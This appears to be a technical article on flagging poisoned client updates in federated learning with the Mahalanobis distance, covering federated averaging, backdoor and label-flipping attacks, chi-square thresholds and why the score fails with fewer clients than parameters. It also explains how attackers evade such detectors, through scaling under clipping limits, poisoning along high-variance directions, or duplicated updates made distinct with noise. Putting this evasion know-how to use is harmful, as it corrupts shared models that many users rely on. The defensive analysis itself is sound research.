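# Using Mahalanobis distance to flag anomalous client updates in federated learning

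## Client updates, poisoning and the server's detection problem

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit scoring at WeBank among the method's later uses.

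The server never sees the data, so it cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. An attacker who controls a client can send any update. One defence is to compare the updates that arrive in the same round and exclude those that look anomalous. The Mahalanobis distance measures how anomalous an update is by its distance from the average, scaled by the covariance of honest updates.

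### One round of training

The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current model, a long list of parameters w. Each client then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own examples: it takes a small batch, nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the prediction error on that batch, and repeats this for one or more passes through its data. Finally it subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with. The difference is its update, a vector u with one entry per parameter. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the model:

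w(new) = w(old) + p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ, with pᵢ = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Here n is the number of clients in the round and mᵢ is the number of training examples that client i holds. McMahan and colleagues called this federated averaging. They wrote it as an average of the clients' finished models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) points out that clients declare the size of their own datasets and nobody checks, so an attacker can gain extra weight by overstating its count.

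Weighting clients equally gives little protection against an attacker. Suppose nine honest clients each send +0.1 for a single parameter, and a tenth, malicious client wants the model to move by −0.5. If it sends −5.9, the sum is 0.9 − 5.9 = −5 and the average is −0.5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that under any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one client that knows the other updates can force any result.

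An attacker who knows nothing about the other clients does nearly as well. Multiplying the desired change by ten gives −5, and the average is then −0.41. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, using ten clients and a classifier for pictures of clothing. The one malicious client trained its copy to label a particular sandal as a sneaker and multiplied its update by ten before sending it. After three rounds, the shared model made that mistake with high confidence but still classified other pictures with good accuracy.

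Scaling is easy to spot because it makes the update ten times as long. In norm clipping, the server shrinks any update whose length (its norm) exceeds a threshold M to length M. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes clipping as a defence against scaled updates, but also describes how an attacker can evade it by training the malicious model under a constraint that keeps its update within M after scaling. The server can't detect such an update by its length, so it has to examine the update's direction and the pattern of its entries.

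### Kinds of poisoning, and two measures of success

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, while targeted poisoning aims to cause errors only on chosen ones. A backdoor is a targeted attack that makes the model misbehave only when the input carries a trigger. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. The trigger can be a natural feature, like the stripe, or a small pattern of altered pixels.

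Attackers also differ in what they can alter. In data poisoning, they change a client's training data but not its software. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) studies the simplest version, label flipping, in which malicious clients might relabel all their airplanes as birds. This requires no knowledge of the model. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, which is much more powerful. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious clients to make a backdoor work half the time with model poisoning, compared with 400 for data poisoning. In both kinds of attack, the server receives only the poisoned update.

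Overall accuracy can hide the damage done by poisoning. When 40% of the clients in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment relabelled dogs as cats, the model's accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, while the share of dogs it recognised fell to zero. Researchers therefore judge a defence against backdoors by main-task accuracy (the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right) and attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output).

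In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, plain averaging kept a mean accuracy of 89.6% under seven attacks, most of them backdoors, but the attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time. Norm clipping gave similar results (91.5% and 75.6%). FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar to each other, cut the attack success rate to 47.9% but also reduced accuracy to 49.9%, too low for the model to be useful.

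These averages rank the defences only roughly, because they pool very different attacks and the results for clipping depend on the choice of M. MNIST is also an easy test. When Khan and colleagues ran the same untargeted attack against the trimmed mean on several datasets, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST and by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

### The detection problem

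The server holds n client updates, each a vector of length d, and an unknown fraction ε of them is poisoned. Without access to the clients' data, it must decide which vectors to exclude before averaging the rest. It can err by keeping poisoned vectors or by excluding honest ones. A scoring method reduces each vector to a single number and excludes those whose score crosses a threshold.

Not knowing ε is a problem because several defences need the number of malicious clients as an input, which Shi and colleagues consider an obstacle to practical use. Khan and colleagues report that experiments commonly assume 20% of clients are malicious. They doubt that this is realistic for large public systems, since an attacker would have to compromise 60,000 devices in a system of about 300,000 clients. In their own test at that scale, an untargeted attack with fewer than 5% malicious clients did not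 harm even plain averaging. Backdoor attacks need far fewer malicious clients, such as eight in 80,000, or 0.01%. A server that samples a few dozen clients per round may therefore receive no poisoned updates for many rounds and then a single, carefully made one.

The server must be able to read an update to score it, and secure aggregation is designed to prevent that. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) explained in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* why clients might want this protection. In a typical word-prediction model, some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word, so the non-zero entries of an update reveal which words that person typed.

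In their remedy, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 3 and 5 and share the number 40, they send 43 and −35, and the server still gets the correct sum of 8. Federated averaging needs only the sum. The real protocol masks whole vectors, using arithmetic that wraps around a fixed range, so that each masked vector looks like noise. It also handles clients that drop out halfway. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, reports that the computation required limits each masked group to hundreds of users.

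Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that secure aggregation helps the attacker, because it prevents the server from detecting anomalous updates or tracing them to clients. Researchers have since looked for compromises between secure aggregation and detection. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions two: PEAR, which computes similarity signals on encrypted updates, and FedGT, which uses group testing to find malicious clients. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) avoids the conflict by evaluating only the aggregated model, so it does not score individual updates.

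The difficulty is partly computational. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) note in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that even comparing two protected numbers takes a relatively large amount of computation, and sorting many of them takes more. Their method assumes that the server receives the updates unprotected. A Mahalanobis score requires much more arithmetic than a comparison. In its ordinary form, it suits systems where clients accept that the server reads their updates.

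### Variance, covariance and correlation

Suppose each update has two entries and five honest clients send (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4). Both entries have a mean of 3.

Variance measures how widely an entry scatters around its mean. The first entry deviates from its mean of 3 by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of these deviations add up to 10, and dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 2.5. Dividing by n would slightly underestimate the variance on average, because the mean is calculated from the same five numbers. The second entry has the same variance. The square root of the variance, about 1.58, is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the entry.

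Covariance measures whether two entries move together. Multiplying each client's deviation in the first entry by its deviation in the second gives 2, 2, 0, 2 and 2. These products add up to 8, and dividing by 4 gives a covariance of 2. The positive sign means clients above the mean in one entry tend to be above the mean in the other. A negative covariance would mean they tend to be below it, and a covariance near zero would mean neither tendency prevails.

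The size of a covariance depends on the units, so it helps to divide it by the product of the two standard deviations. The result is the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. Here the correlation is strong, at 2/2.5 = 0.8.

The covariance matrix collects all of this in one table, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry 1** | 2.5 | 2 |
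| **Entry 2** | 2 | 2.5 |

For a model with d parameters, the covariance matrix has d rows and d columns. Here Σ is the true covariance matrix of honest updates, which nobody knows, and S is the sample covariance matrix that the server computes from the updates it has received.

### Distance and angle

Most of the simpler scores use either Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths, and it equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Lesaignoux and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between each update and the sum of all the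 updates, and exclude updates that score below a threshold. FLTrust, one of the defences in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, instead compares each update with one that the server computes on its own small, clean dataset.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, is the best-known early defence built on Euclidean distance. To withstand f poisoned updates out of n, the server adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several updates with the smallest totals. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust.

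A sixth client joining the five above might send either (5, 5) or (5, 1). Both points lie 2.83 from the honest mean of (3, 3), so they are equally suspicious by Euclidean distance. But the honest clients' two entries tend to rise together, a pattern that (5, 5) follows and (5, 1) breaks. Krum does only slightly better than Euclidean distance. With f = 1, it gives (5, 1) a total of 26, compared with 24 for each of the honest updates (1, 2) and (4, 5).

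Differences in variance cause a second problem. Suppose honest clients never change a third parameter by more than 0.01. A poisoned update that changes it by 0.5 makes a change at least fifty times larger than any honest client's, but adds only 0.25 to a squared Euclidean distance that can already reach 8 from ordinary differences in the other two parameters. Neurotoxin, one of the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, places its backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change, so that later rounds do not overwrite it.

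Cosine similarity ignores the length of an update. An update of (30, 30) points exactly along the honest mean and scores a perfect 1, while the honest update (1, 2) scores 0.95. Cosine similarity also ignores how often honest updates turn in a given direction. The Mahalanobis distance includes the information in the covariance matrix, which all these scores leave out, by rescaling with the inverse of that matrix.

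The difficulty is the size of the covariance matrix. The example had five updates with two entries each, but in real rounds the entries far outnumber the updates. Tolpegin and colleagues drew 5 clients per round from a pool of 50, and Bhagoji and colleagues used 10. Khan and colleagues drew 50 per round in their large test, from about 342,000 users of the Stack Overflow website. They say that when the clients are hospitals or banks, there are usually no more than 100 in total. The parameters, by contrast, number in the millions. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks in 2016 with 199,210 and 1,663,370 parameters, both tiny by present standards. The covariance matrix for the second network has about 1.4 trillion distinct entries, which would have to be estimated from the 83 million numbers in a round with 50 clients.

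## How the Mahalanobis distance scores an update

To judge how unusual a single number is, statisticians divide its deviation from the mean by the standard deviation. The Mahalanobis distance extends this division to many parameters at once and takes the correlations between them into account. If x is an update, μ the mean of honest updates and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

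Here x − μ is the column of deviations, the ᵀ turns it into a row, and Σ⁻¹, the inverse of Σ, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by Σ. Multiplying the row, the matrix and the column in that order gives a single number, and the distance D is its square root. (Lowercase d is the number of coordinates.) With one parameter, Σ is the variance, and D is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean.

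The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the distance in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). According to The Wire, he had used an earlier form in a 1925 paper on how closely Anglo-Indians resembled the caste groups of Bengal. He compared physical traits one at a time, then combined the results into a single "caste distance".

### Two updates compared

Suppose updates have two parameters, and that honest updates have mean zero, variance 1 in both parameters and a correlation of 0.9. Then Σ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its inverse has 1/0.19 on the diagonal and −0.9/0.19 elsewhere, so for an update (a, b) the formula becomes

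D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

Update A is (2, 2). Its squared distance is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.21, so D = 2.05. Update B is (1.2, −1.2). Its squared distance is (1.44 + 2.592 + 1.44)/0.19 = 28.8, so D = 5.37.

A is more suspicious than B by Euclidean length, at 2.83 against 1.70. Checking each parameter separately gives the same ranking, since both of A's entries are 2 standard deviations from the mean and both of B's are only 1.2. The Mahalanobis distance ranks B as more suspicious because the middle term, −1.8ab, lowers the score when the two entries have the same sign and raises it when they have opposite signs. B moves the two parameters in opposite directions, which honest clients almost never do.

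The formula also separates the sixth client's two possible updates in the earlier example, (5, 5) and (5, 1), which are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the honest mean. With the covariance matrix of the five honest updates, the Mahalanobis distance is 1.33 for (5, 5) and 4 for (5, 1).

### Euclidean distance after whitening

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that gives every coordinate variance 1 and removes the correlations between them. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) presents it as a generalisation of dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, which also gives variance 1 but leaves the correlations in place.

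Let W be the matrix that makes this change, so that the whitened update is z = W(x − μ). The covariance matrix of z is WΣWᵀ, and whitening requires this to equal the identity matrix I, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying both sides of WΣWᵀ = I by W on the right gives WΣWᵀW = W. Cancelling the W on the left leaves ΣWᵀW = I, which means that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The squared Euclidean length of z is therefore

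zᵀz = (x − μ)ᵀ WᵀW (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = D²

In other words, the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance from the mean, measured in whitened coordinates.

As Kessy and colleagues point out, infinitely many matrices satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, because whitened data stay white after any rotation. One common choice sends A to (1.45, 1.45) and B to (3.79, −3.79). Another sends A to (2.05, 0) and B to (0, 5.37). Both give the same D because a rotation doesn't change lengths.

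The Mahalanobis distance also does not depend on the scale of each parameter. If a server multiplied one parameter by 1,000 in every update, the covariance matrix would change to match, and every distance would stay the same. This is convenient for neural networks, because the typical size of parameter changes can differ widely between layers.

### A sum over directions

A second way to write D² shows where a high score comes from. Any covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d, along which the data are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along vⱼ. If V is the matrix with the eigenvectors as columns and Λ the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, then Σ = VΛVᵀ. Inverting Σ inverts only the eigenvalues, so Σ⁻¹ = VΛ⁻¹Vᵀ, and substituting this into the definition gives

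D² = (v₁ᵀ(x − μ))² / λ₁ + … + (v_dᵀ(x − μ))² / λ_d

Each term is the squared deviation along one direction, divided by the variance of honest updates in that direction. In the two-parameter example, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1), where both parameters move together, and (1, −1), where they move in opposite directions. The variance is 1.9 along the first and 0.1 along the second.

| | A = (2, 2) | B = (1.2, −1.2) |
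|---|---|---|
| Squared deviation along (1, 1), divided by 1.9 | 8 / 1.9 = 4.21 | 0 |
| Squared deviation along (1, −1), divided by 0.1 | 0 | 2.88 / 0.1 = 28.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance D | 2.05 | 5.37 |
| Euclidean length | 2.83 | 1.70 |

The points at a given Mahalanobis distance from the mean form an ellipse about 4.4 times as long as it is wide. In more dimensions they form an ellipsoid whose longest axis lies along the direction in which honest updates vary most.

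A parameter that honest clients barely change has little effect on Euclidean distance but a large effect on Mahalanobis distance. If its standard deviation is 0.005 and it is uncorrelated with the others, a deviation of 0.5 from its mean adds (0.5/0.005)² = 10,000 to D².

### Why poisoned updates can score high

The distance is useful for detection only if honest updates vary much less in some directions than in others, and poisoning pushes updates in the directions where honest ones vary little. The first condition probably holds, because honest clients all train the same model with the same procedure.

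A linear model that predicts an output as wξ + b from one input ξ shows how this happens. If the model's error on an example is e, the gradient of the squared error is 2eξ for w and 2e for b. If all inputs are close to 5, every client's first step therefore changes w by about five times as much as b, whatever its errors are. The size and sign of the step can vary greatly between clients, but this ratio hardly varies. *Exploiting Correlations in Federated Learning* (Edin, Kieffer and colleagues, 2026) also uses linear regression to explain how data can make the entries of an update depend on each other.

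Neural networks are harder to analyse, but measurements suggest the same conclusion. *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning* (2022) reports that, for several networks and datasets, the gradients produced during training lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. In *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (2023), Xie, Xian and colleagues collected 2,500 updates from a digit-recognition network with 4.3 million parameters. They needed far fewer than 2,500 directions to account for 95% to 99.9% of the variance.

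The pattern varies, though. Edin and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 20 clients and tracked how similar the clients' updates were. When the clients had similar data, the similarity was high at first and fell substantially later in training. When each client had at most four of the ten digits, the similarity was lower at first but steadier. Their measure includes the clients' shared mean, which the Mahalanobis distance subtracts, so the results are only indirect evidence about Σ. They still suggest that a covariance matrix from one stage of training may not fit another.

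The second condition depends on the attacker. A malicious client adds an objective that honest clients don't have, such as linking a trigger to a label, and the resulting change need not lie in the directions in which honest updates vary. Xie and colleagues tested a related idea with a detector called FedRR. Their server treated the first 50 rounds as free of attacks and used them to find the main directions of variation. In later rounds, it removed the part of each update that lay along those directions and measured the length of the remainder. This weighting is cruder than the Mahalanobis distance because it ignores deviations in high-variance directions and counts all others equally.

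FedRR then ranked the clients by this length and raised an alarm when one of them kept ranking high. Xie and colleagues also ran the same procedure on the full length of each update, with both versions set to give a false alarm every 30 rounds on average. When one of the five clients added small random noise to its parameters, FedRR raised an alarm after about 4 rounds, while the full-length version took 21 or 22. When a client flipped a few of its labels, FedRR took between 4 and 5 rounds and the full-length version took about 8.

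The experiment shows that an update's direction can reveal poisoning that barely changes its length, but the conditions were favourable. All clients had similar data, the first 50 rounds were clean, and the attacker did not try to imitate honest variation. Random noise is also easy to detect, because it spreads over millions of directions and honest updates hardly vary in most of them.

For backdoors, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, supply a theoretical argument. They analysed a filter that works on the network's internal representations of the data, which clients average and send to the server. They assumed that clean and poisoned representations follow two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions whose means differ by a vector Δ, and defined the separation between them as

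ρ = ‖Σ^(−1/2) Δ‖

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean representations, Σ^(−1/2) is one of its whitening matrices and ‖ ‖ denotes Euclidean length. So ρ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means. Wang and colleagues proved that if there are enough clients, if the poisoned fraction ε is small and if ρ is large enough, the filter can reduce that fraction from ε to a constant times ε³. The required ρ grows with √(log(1/ε) + ξ), where ξ is a bound on how widely the poisoned representations scatter relative to the clean ones. The Euclidean length of Δ plays no part in the condition. A small shift in a low-variance direction can satisfy it, and a large shift in a high-variance direction can fail to.

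### Poison in a high-variance direction

Dividing by variance helps an attacker who wants to move the model in a direction where honest clients' updates already vary widely. If the server in the two-parameter example excludes every update with D above 3, an attacker can send an update of length up to 0.95 along (1, −1), but up to 4.14 along (1, 1). An attacker who wants the change (2, 2) can therefore send update A without being excluded.

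D measures how rare an update would be among honest clients. It doesn't measure the update's effect on the model's behaviour, so a harmful update with an ordinary pattern scores low and a harmless one with an odd pattern scores high. Large differences between clients' data make the problem worse because they increase the variance in some directions, which lets an attacker make larger changes in those directions without scoring high.

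D also ignores how close the poisoned updates are to each other. *STAR-FL* (2026) describes poisoned updates as more alike than honest ones, because malicious clients share a goal. That similarity could help detect them, but if they cluster tightly near the honest mean, each has a small D.

*Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) used the Mahalanobis distance to detect simulated reactor accidents from 96 plant measurements. An accident such as a loss of coolant shifts pressure, temperature and flow together, even if no single reading is extreme. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the detector flagged 96.6% of accident samples. It ranked an accident sample above a normal one 99.89% of the time, compared with 99.32% for a detector that checked each measurement separately. The test also showed that performance can drop when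 anomalies stay small.

Ohemeng and Sheldon then simulated an attacker who made the sensor readings drift by half a standard deviation. The Mahalanobis detector flagged only 1.5% of those samples, barely more than its false-alarm rate. The accidents had been easy to detect because they were large, but an attacker can keep changes small.

### Setting the threshold

To exclude updates, the server needs a threshold for D². If honest updates follow a Gaussian distribution and the server knows μ and Σ, it can calculate one exactly. Whitening turns a Gaussian update into d independent numbers, z₁ to z_d, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0 and variance 1). Since D² is the sum of their squares,

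D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

it follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is by definition the distribution of such a sum. The server decides what share q of honest updates it is willing to exclude, and sets the threshold at the value that a chi-square variable exceeds with probability q.

In two dimensions, the probability that an honest update's D² exceeds t is e^(−t/2). For q = 1%, the threshold is −2 ln(0.01) = 9.21. Update A, with D² = 4.21, is below it, and about 12% of honest updates would score at least as high. Update B, with D² = 28.8, is far above it. An honest client would produce a score that high about once in 1.8 million updates.

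The degrees of freedom should equal the number of variables. An early ecology paper gave them as one less, and Etherington (2019), in *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, traced that mistake through the ecological literature and into a popular software package. A server that made the same mistake in two dimensions would set its threshold at 6.63 and exclude 3.6% of honest updates instead of 1%.

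Small error rates also add up over many clients. With 50 honest clients in a round and q = 1%, the chance of excluding at least one of them is 39%. To lower that chance to 1%, the server has to set q at about 0.02%. This raises the two-dimensional threshold to 17.0, which update B would still exceed.

Scoring many coordinates at once makes detection harder, even when the server knows Σ perfectly. Each whitened coordinate adds 1 to the average honest score, so the average is d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). If a poisoned update varies like an honest one but is shifted by a Mahalanobis distance of ρ, its average score is d + ρ², so the shift stands out only if ρ² is large compared with √(2d).

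With a threshold that excludes 1% of honest updates, the server catches a shift as large as B's (ρ² = 28.8) more than 99% of the time in two dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the threshold is 135.8 and the server catches it about a third of the time. In 10,000 dimensions, honest scores average 10,000 with a standard deviation of 141, the threshold is about 10,332, and the server catches the shift 1.7% of the time, barely above the 1% rate for honest updates. The low-variance direction still adds 28.8 to the score, but this is small compared with the ordinary variation from the other 9,999 directions.

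### Assumptions behind the score

The exact threshold assumes that honest updates are Gaussian, and real ones may not be. Xie and colleagues saw no convincing probability model for client updates, which are intermediate steps of an optimisation, so FedRR compares ranks instead. Without the Gaussian assumption, the average of D² is still d, because each whitened coordinate still has variance 1. This guarantees only that at most a fraction d/t of honest updates exceed a threshold t. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in two dimensions, the server would need a threshold of 200 instead of 9.21, and update B would pass.

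The score also assumes that honest clients form one population around one mean. Suppose honest clients hold two kinds of data, so half send values near −3 for some parameter and half send values near +3. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3, so every honest client has a D of about 1, while a poisoned update of 0, which resembles none of them, has a D of 0.

Finally, the formula needs the true μ and Σ, which the server has to replace with the sample mean and the sample covariance S. *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index* defines this version of the distance separately. Both estimates come from a few updates that may include poisoned ones. Errors in the smallest eigenvalues distort D² the most, because the formula divides by them. If the server estimated the variance along (1, −1) as 0.01 instead of the true 0.1, an honest client's deviation of one true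 standard deviation in that direction would add 10 to D² instead of 1, and the server would exclude the client.

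## What happens with fewer clients than parameters

The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance of honest updates in each direction. If the server estimates those variances from fewer updates than there are parameters, most of the estimates are zero and the distance is undefined. The standard fix, the pseudoinverse, avoids dividing by zero but gives every update the same score.

### Why the sample covariance has no inverse

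The server first subtracts the mean x̄ from each of the n updates. The resulting deviations, x₁ − x̄ to xₙ − x̄, add up to zero, so the last one is minus the sum of the others. The deviations therefore span at most n − 1 dimensions, however many parameters the model has. For example, the deviations of two updates lie on a line, and those of three lie in a plane.

If d is n or more, at least one direction v is perpendicular to every deviation. Multiplying S by v gives

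Sv = [(x₁ − x̄)(x₁ − x̄)ᵀv + … + (xₙ − x̄)(xₙ − x̄)ᵀv] / (n − 1) = 0

because each product (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀv is zero. An inverse would have to turn 0 back into v, which no matrix can do. Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006), in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*, published a proof for astronomers, who had run into the problem when they estimated covariance matrices from too few simulations.

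If 50 clients sent updates to the larger of McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition networks in one round, the estimated variance of those updates would be positive in 49 directions and zero in the other 1,663,321. Honest clients may well vary in the zero-variance directions too, but 50 updates are too few to measure that variation.

The size of the covariance matrix is a more obvious obstacle, though easier to get around. A model with 11 million parameters, about as many as the image classifier ResNet-18, has a covariance matrix with 121 trillion entries. The matrix is symmetric, so about half of them are distinct, and storing those at four bytes each takes 242 terabytes. Inverting it by standard methods would take on the order of 10²¹ multiplications. But the 50 updates used to calculate S take up only 2.2 gigabytes, and the server can calculate the scores from a 50 × 50 table of products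 between deviations, without constructing S. More storage would not recover the missing variances, because the data do not contain them.

### Every update gets the same score

When S has no inverse, the usual substitute is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, S⁺. It has the same eigenvectors as S, with each non-zero eigenvalue replaced by its reciprocal and each zero left as zero. This drops every direction with zero estimated variance from the sum in the previous section. The server could get the same result by describing the n updates with n − 1 coordinates, which is enough to represent them without loss, and calculating the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in those coordinates.

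Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, proved that the resulting scores carry no information. If d is at least n − 1 and the deviations span n − 1 independent directions, every update has

D² = (n − 1)² / n

They had not found this result in the literature, although statisticians had used the distance for more than 70 years.

The proof is short. Let X be the matrix with the n deviations as its rows, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 1). The squared distances are the diagonal entries of

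XS⁺Xᵀ = (n − 1)P, where P = X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ

P is a projection matrix with n rows and n columns: it leaves the columns of X unchanged and turns any vector perpendicular to all of them into zero. Each column of X lists the clients' deviations in one parameter, so its entries add up to zero. Lists of n numbers that add up to zero form a space of n − 1 dimensions. If the columns of X span n − 1 independent directions, they fill this space, and P is the projection onto it. That projection subtracts the mean of the n numbers from each of them, so

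P = I − 11ᵀ/n

where 1 is the column of n ones and 11ᵀ is the n × n matrix filled with ones. Every diagonal entry of P equals 1 − 1/n. Multiplying by n − 1 gives (n − 1)²/n for every update. The contents of the updates have dropped out of the calculation.

For three updates the score should be 4/3. Suppose two clients send (0, 0) and (3, 0), and a third sends (0, 300). The mean is (1, 100), and S has 3 and 30,000 on its diagonal and −150 elsewhere. For a deviation (a, b), the formula becomes

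D² = (30,000a² + 300ab + 3b²) / 67,500

| Update | Deviation | Numerator | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−1, −100) | 30,000 + 30,000 + 30,000 = 90,000 | 4/3 |
| (3, 0) | (2, −100) | 120,000 − 60,000 + 30,000 = 90,000 | 4/3 |
| (0, 300) | (−1, 200) | 30,000 − 60,000 + 120,000 = 90,000 | 4/3 |

Replacing 300 with 3 million would not change the last column. S still has an ordinary inverse in this example because d = n − 1, but the scores are equal anyway.

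Distances between updates are just as uninformative. Pires and Branco showed that after whitening with S, any two updates are √(2(n − 1)) apart. Three updates form an equilateral triangle, four form a regular tetrahedron, and larger numbers form a regular simplex, the equivalent shape in more dimensions. Running Krum on the whitened updates would give every client the same score.

A better-known but weaker result about simplices holds without whitening. *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (Hall, Marron and Neeman, 2005) showed that if n stays fixed while d grows, the data tend towards the corners of a regular simplex, provided the variables are almost independent. *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions* (Ahn, Marron and colleagues, 2007) relaxed that condition. Both results describe a tendency among points drawn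 from one distribution, so an update scaled up by a factor of ten would still stand out by its Euclidean distance, though it would not stand out after whitening with S.

### Ways around the equal scores that fail

The equal-score result assumes that the deviations are as independent as they can be. An attacker can break that assumption by sending the same update from several clients, which makes the scores misleading rather than just useless. If k of the n clients send identical updates and the rest are independent, then by the same projection argument each copy scores (n − 1)(1/k − 1/n), while every other client still scores (n − 1)²/n. With 50 clients and five copies, the copies score 8.8 and the honest clients 48.0, so a server that excluded the highest scores would exclude honest clients. If the attacker added a tiny amount of independent noise to each copy, all the scores would be 48.0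 again.

Scoring a new update against S⁺ has a different flaw. The pseudo-inverse ignores any deviation outside the directions that the earlier updates spanned. Suppose the three clients in the example had each also sent 0 for a third parameter. A fourth client that sent (1, 100, 1,000,000) would get a score of 0, because its only deviation from the mean is in a direction that the pseudo-inverse ignores.

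Correcting the pseudo-inverse is difficult too. Hartlap and colleagues simulated 60 observations of up to 240 variables and compared S⁺ with the true inverse. The error depended strongly on the true covariance matrix, so no single correction factor would work, and they strongly advised against using S⁺ in this way. *Reviving pseudo-inverses* (2024) derives how S⁺ behaves in high dimensions without assuming Gaussian data, and uses this to build better estimates of the inverse. Within a round, though, clients with equal scores stay tied if the correction only multiplies S⁺ by a constant.

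The server might instead search for a single direction in which some update stands out. When d is at least n − 1, it will always find one. Pires and Branco proved that, for any arrangement of the n points, some projection of the data produces it. This includes arrangements in which all the points but one coincide, and the remaining point can be any client's update.

Pires and Branco tested the practical effect with five published outlier detectors, using simulated Gaussian data that matched a set of 40 tumour samples with 2,000 gene measurements each. The data contained no outliers, and each detector was set to flag 2.5% of normal samples, or one in 40. Over 500 simulations, the median number of samples flagged was 12 for ROBPCA and 17 for SIGN1, which both look for outlying projections. Two other detectors, which first reduced the data to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis,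 flagged a median of two. When Pires and Branco kept only five measurements, ROBPCA and SIGN1 came much closer to the intended rate.

Pires and Branco concluded that nobody can separate outliers from other points in this setting without external information. A server can supply this information by assuming a simpler form for Σ, as ridge and shrinkage estimates do, or by taking the covariance from other updates. Otherwise it has to compare the updates in far fewer than n coordinates.

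### The highest possible score

The problem begins well before d reaches n. When d is at most n − 1 and S has an inverse, the projection P has d dimensions. The diagonal entries of a projection matrix add up to its number of dimensions, so the n scores add up to (n − 1)d and their average is

average D² = (n − 1)d / n

This holds for any data, honest or poisoned. If one client's score rises, the others' scores must fall by the same total.

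No score can exceed (n − 1)²/n, the value that all of them reach when d = n − 1. This is because P + 11ᵀ/n is also a projection matrix, so its diagonal entries are at most 1, and those of P are at most 1 − 1/n. *Bounds for the largest Mahalanobis distance* (Gath and Hayes, 2006) derives upper and lower bounds for the largest distance and shows that real datasets can attain them.

An example with one parameter shows why the limit exists. Suppose nine clients send 0 and a tenth sends c. The mean is c/10, so the tenth client deviates by 0.9c. The sample variance is 0.1c², almost all of it due to the tenth client. That client's score is 0.81c²/(0.1c²) = 8.1 for any nonzero c, because a larger update increases the squared deviation and the variance by the same factor.

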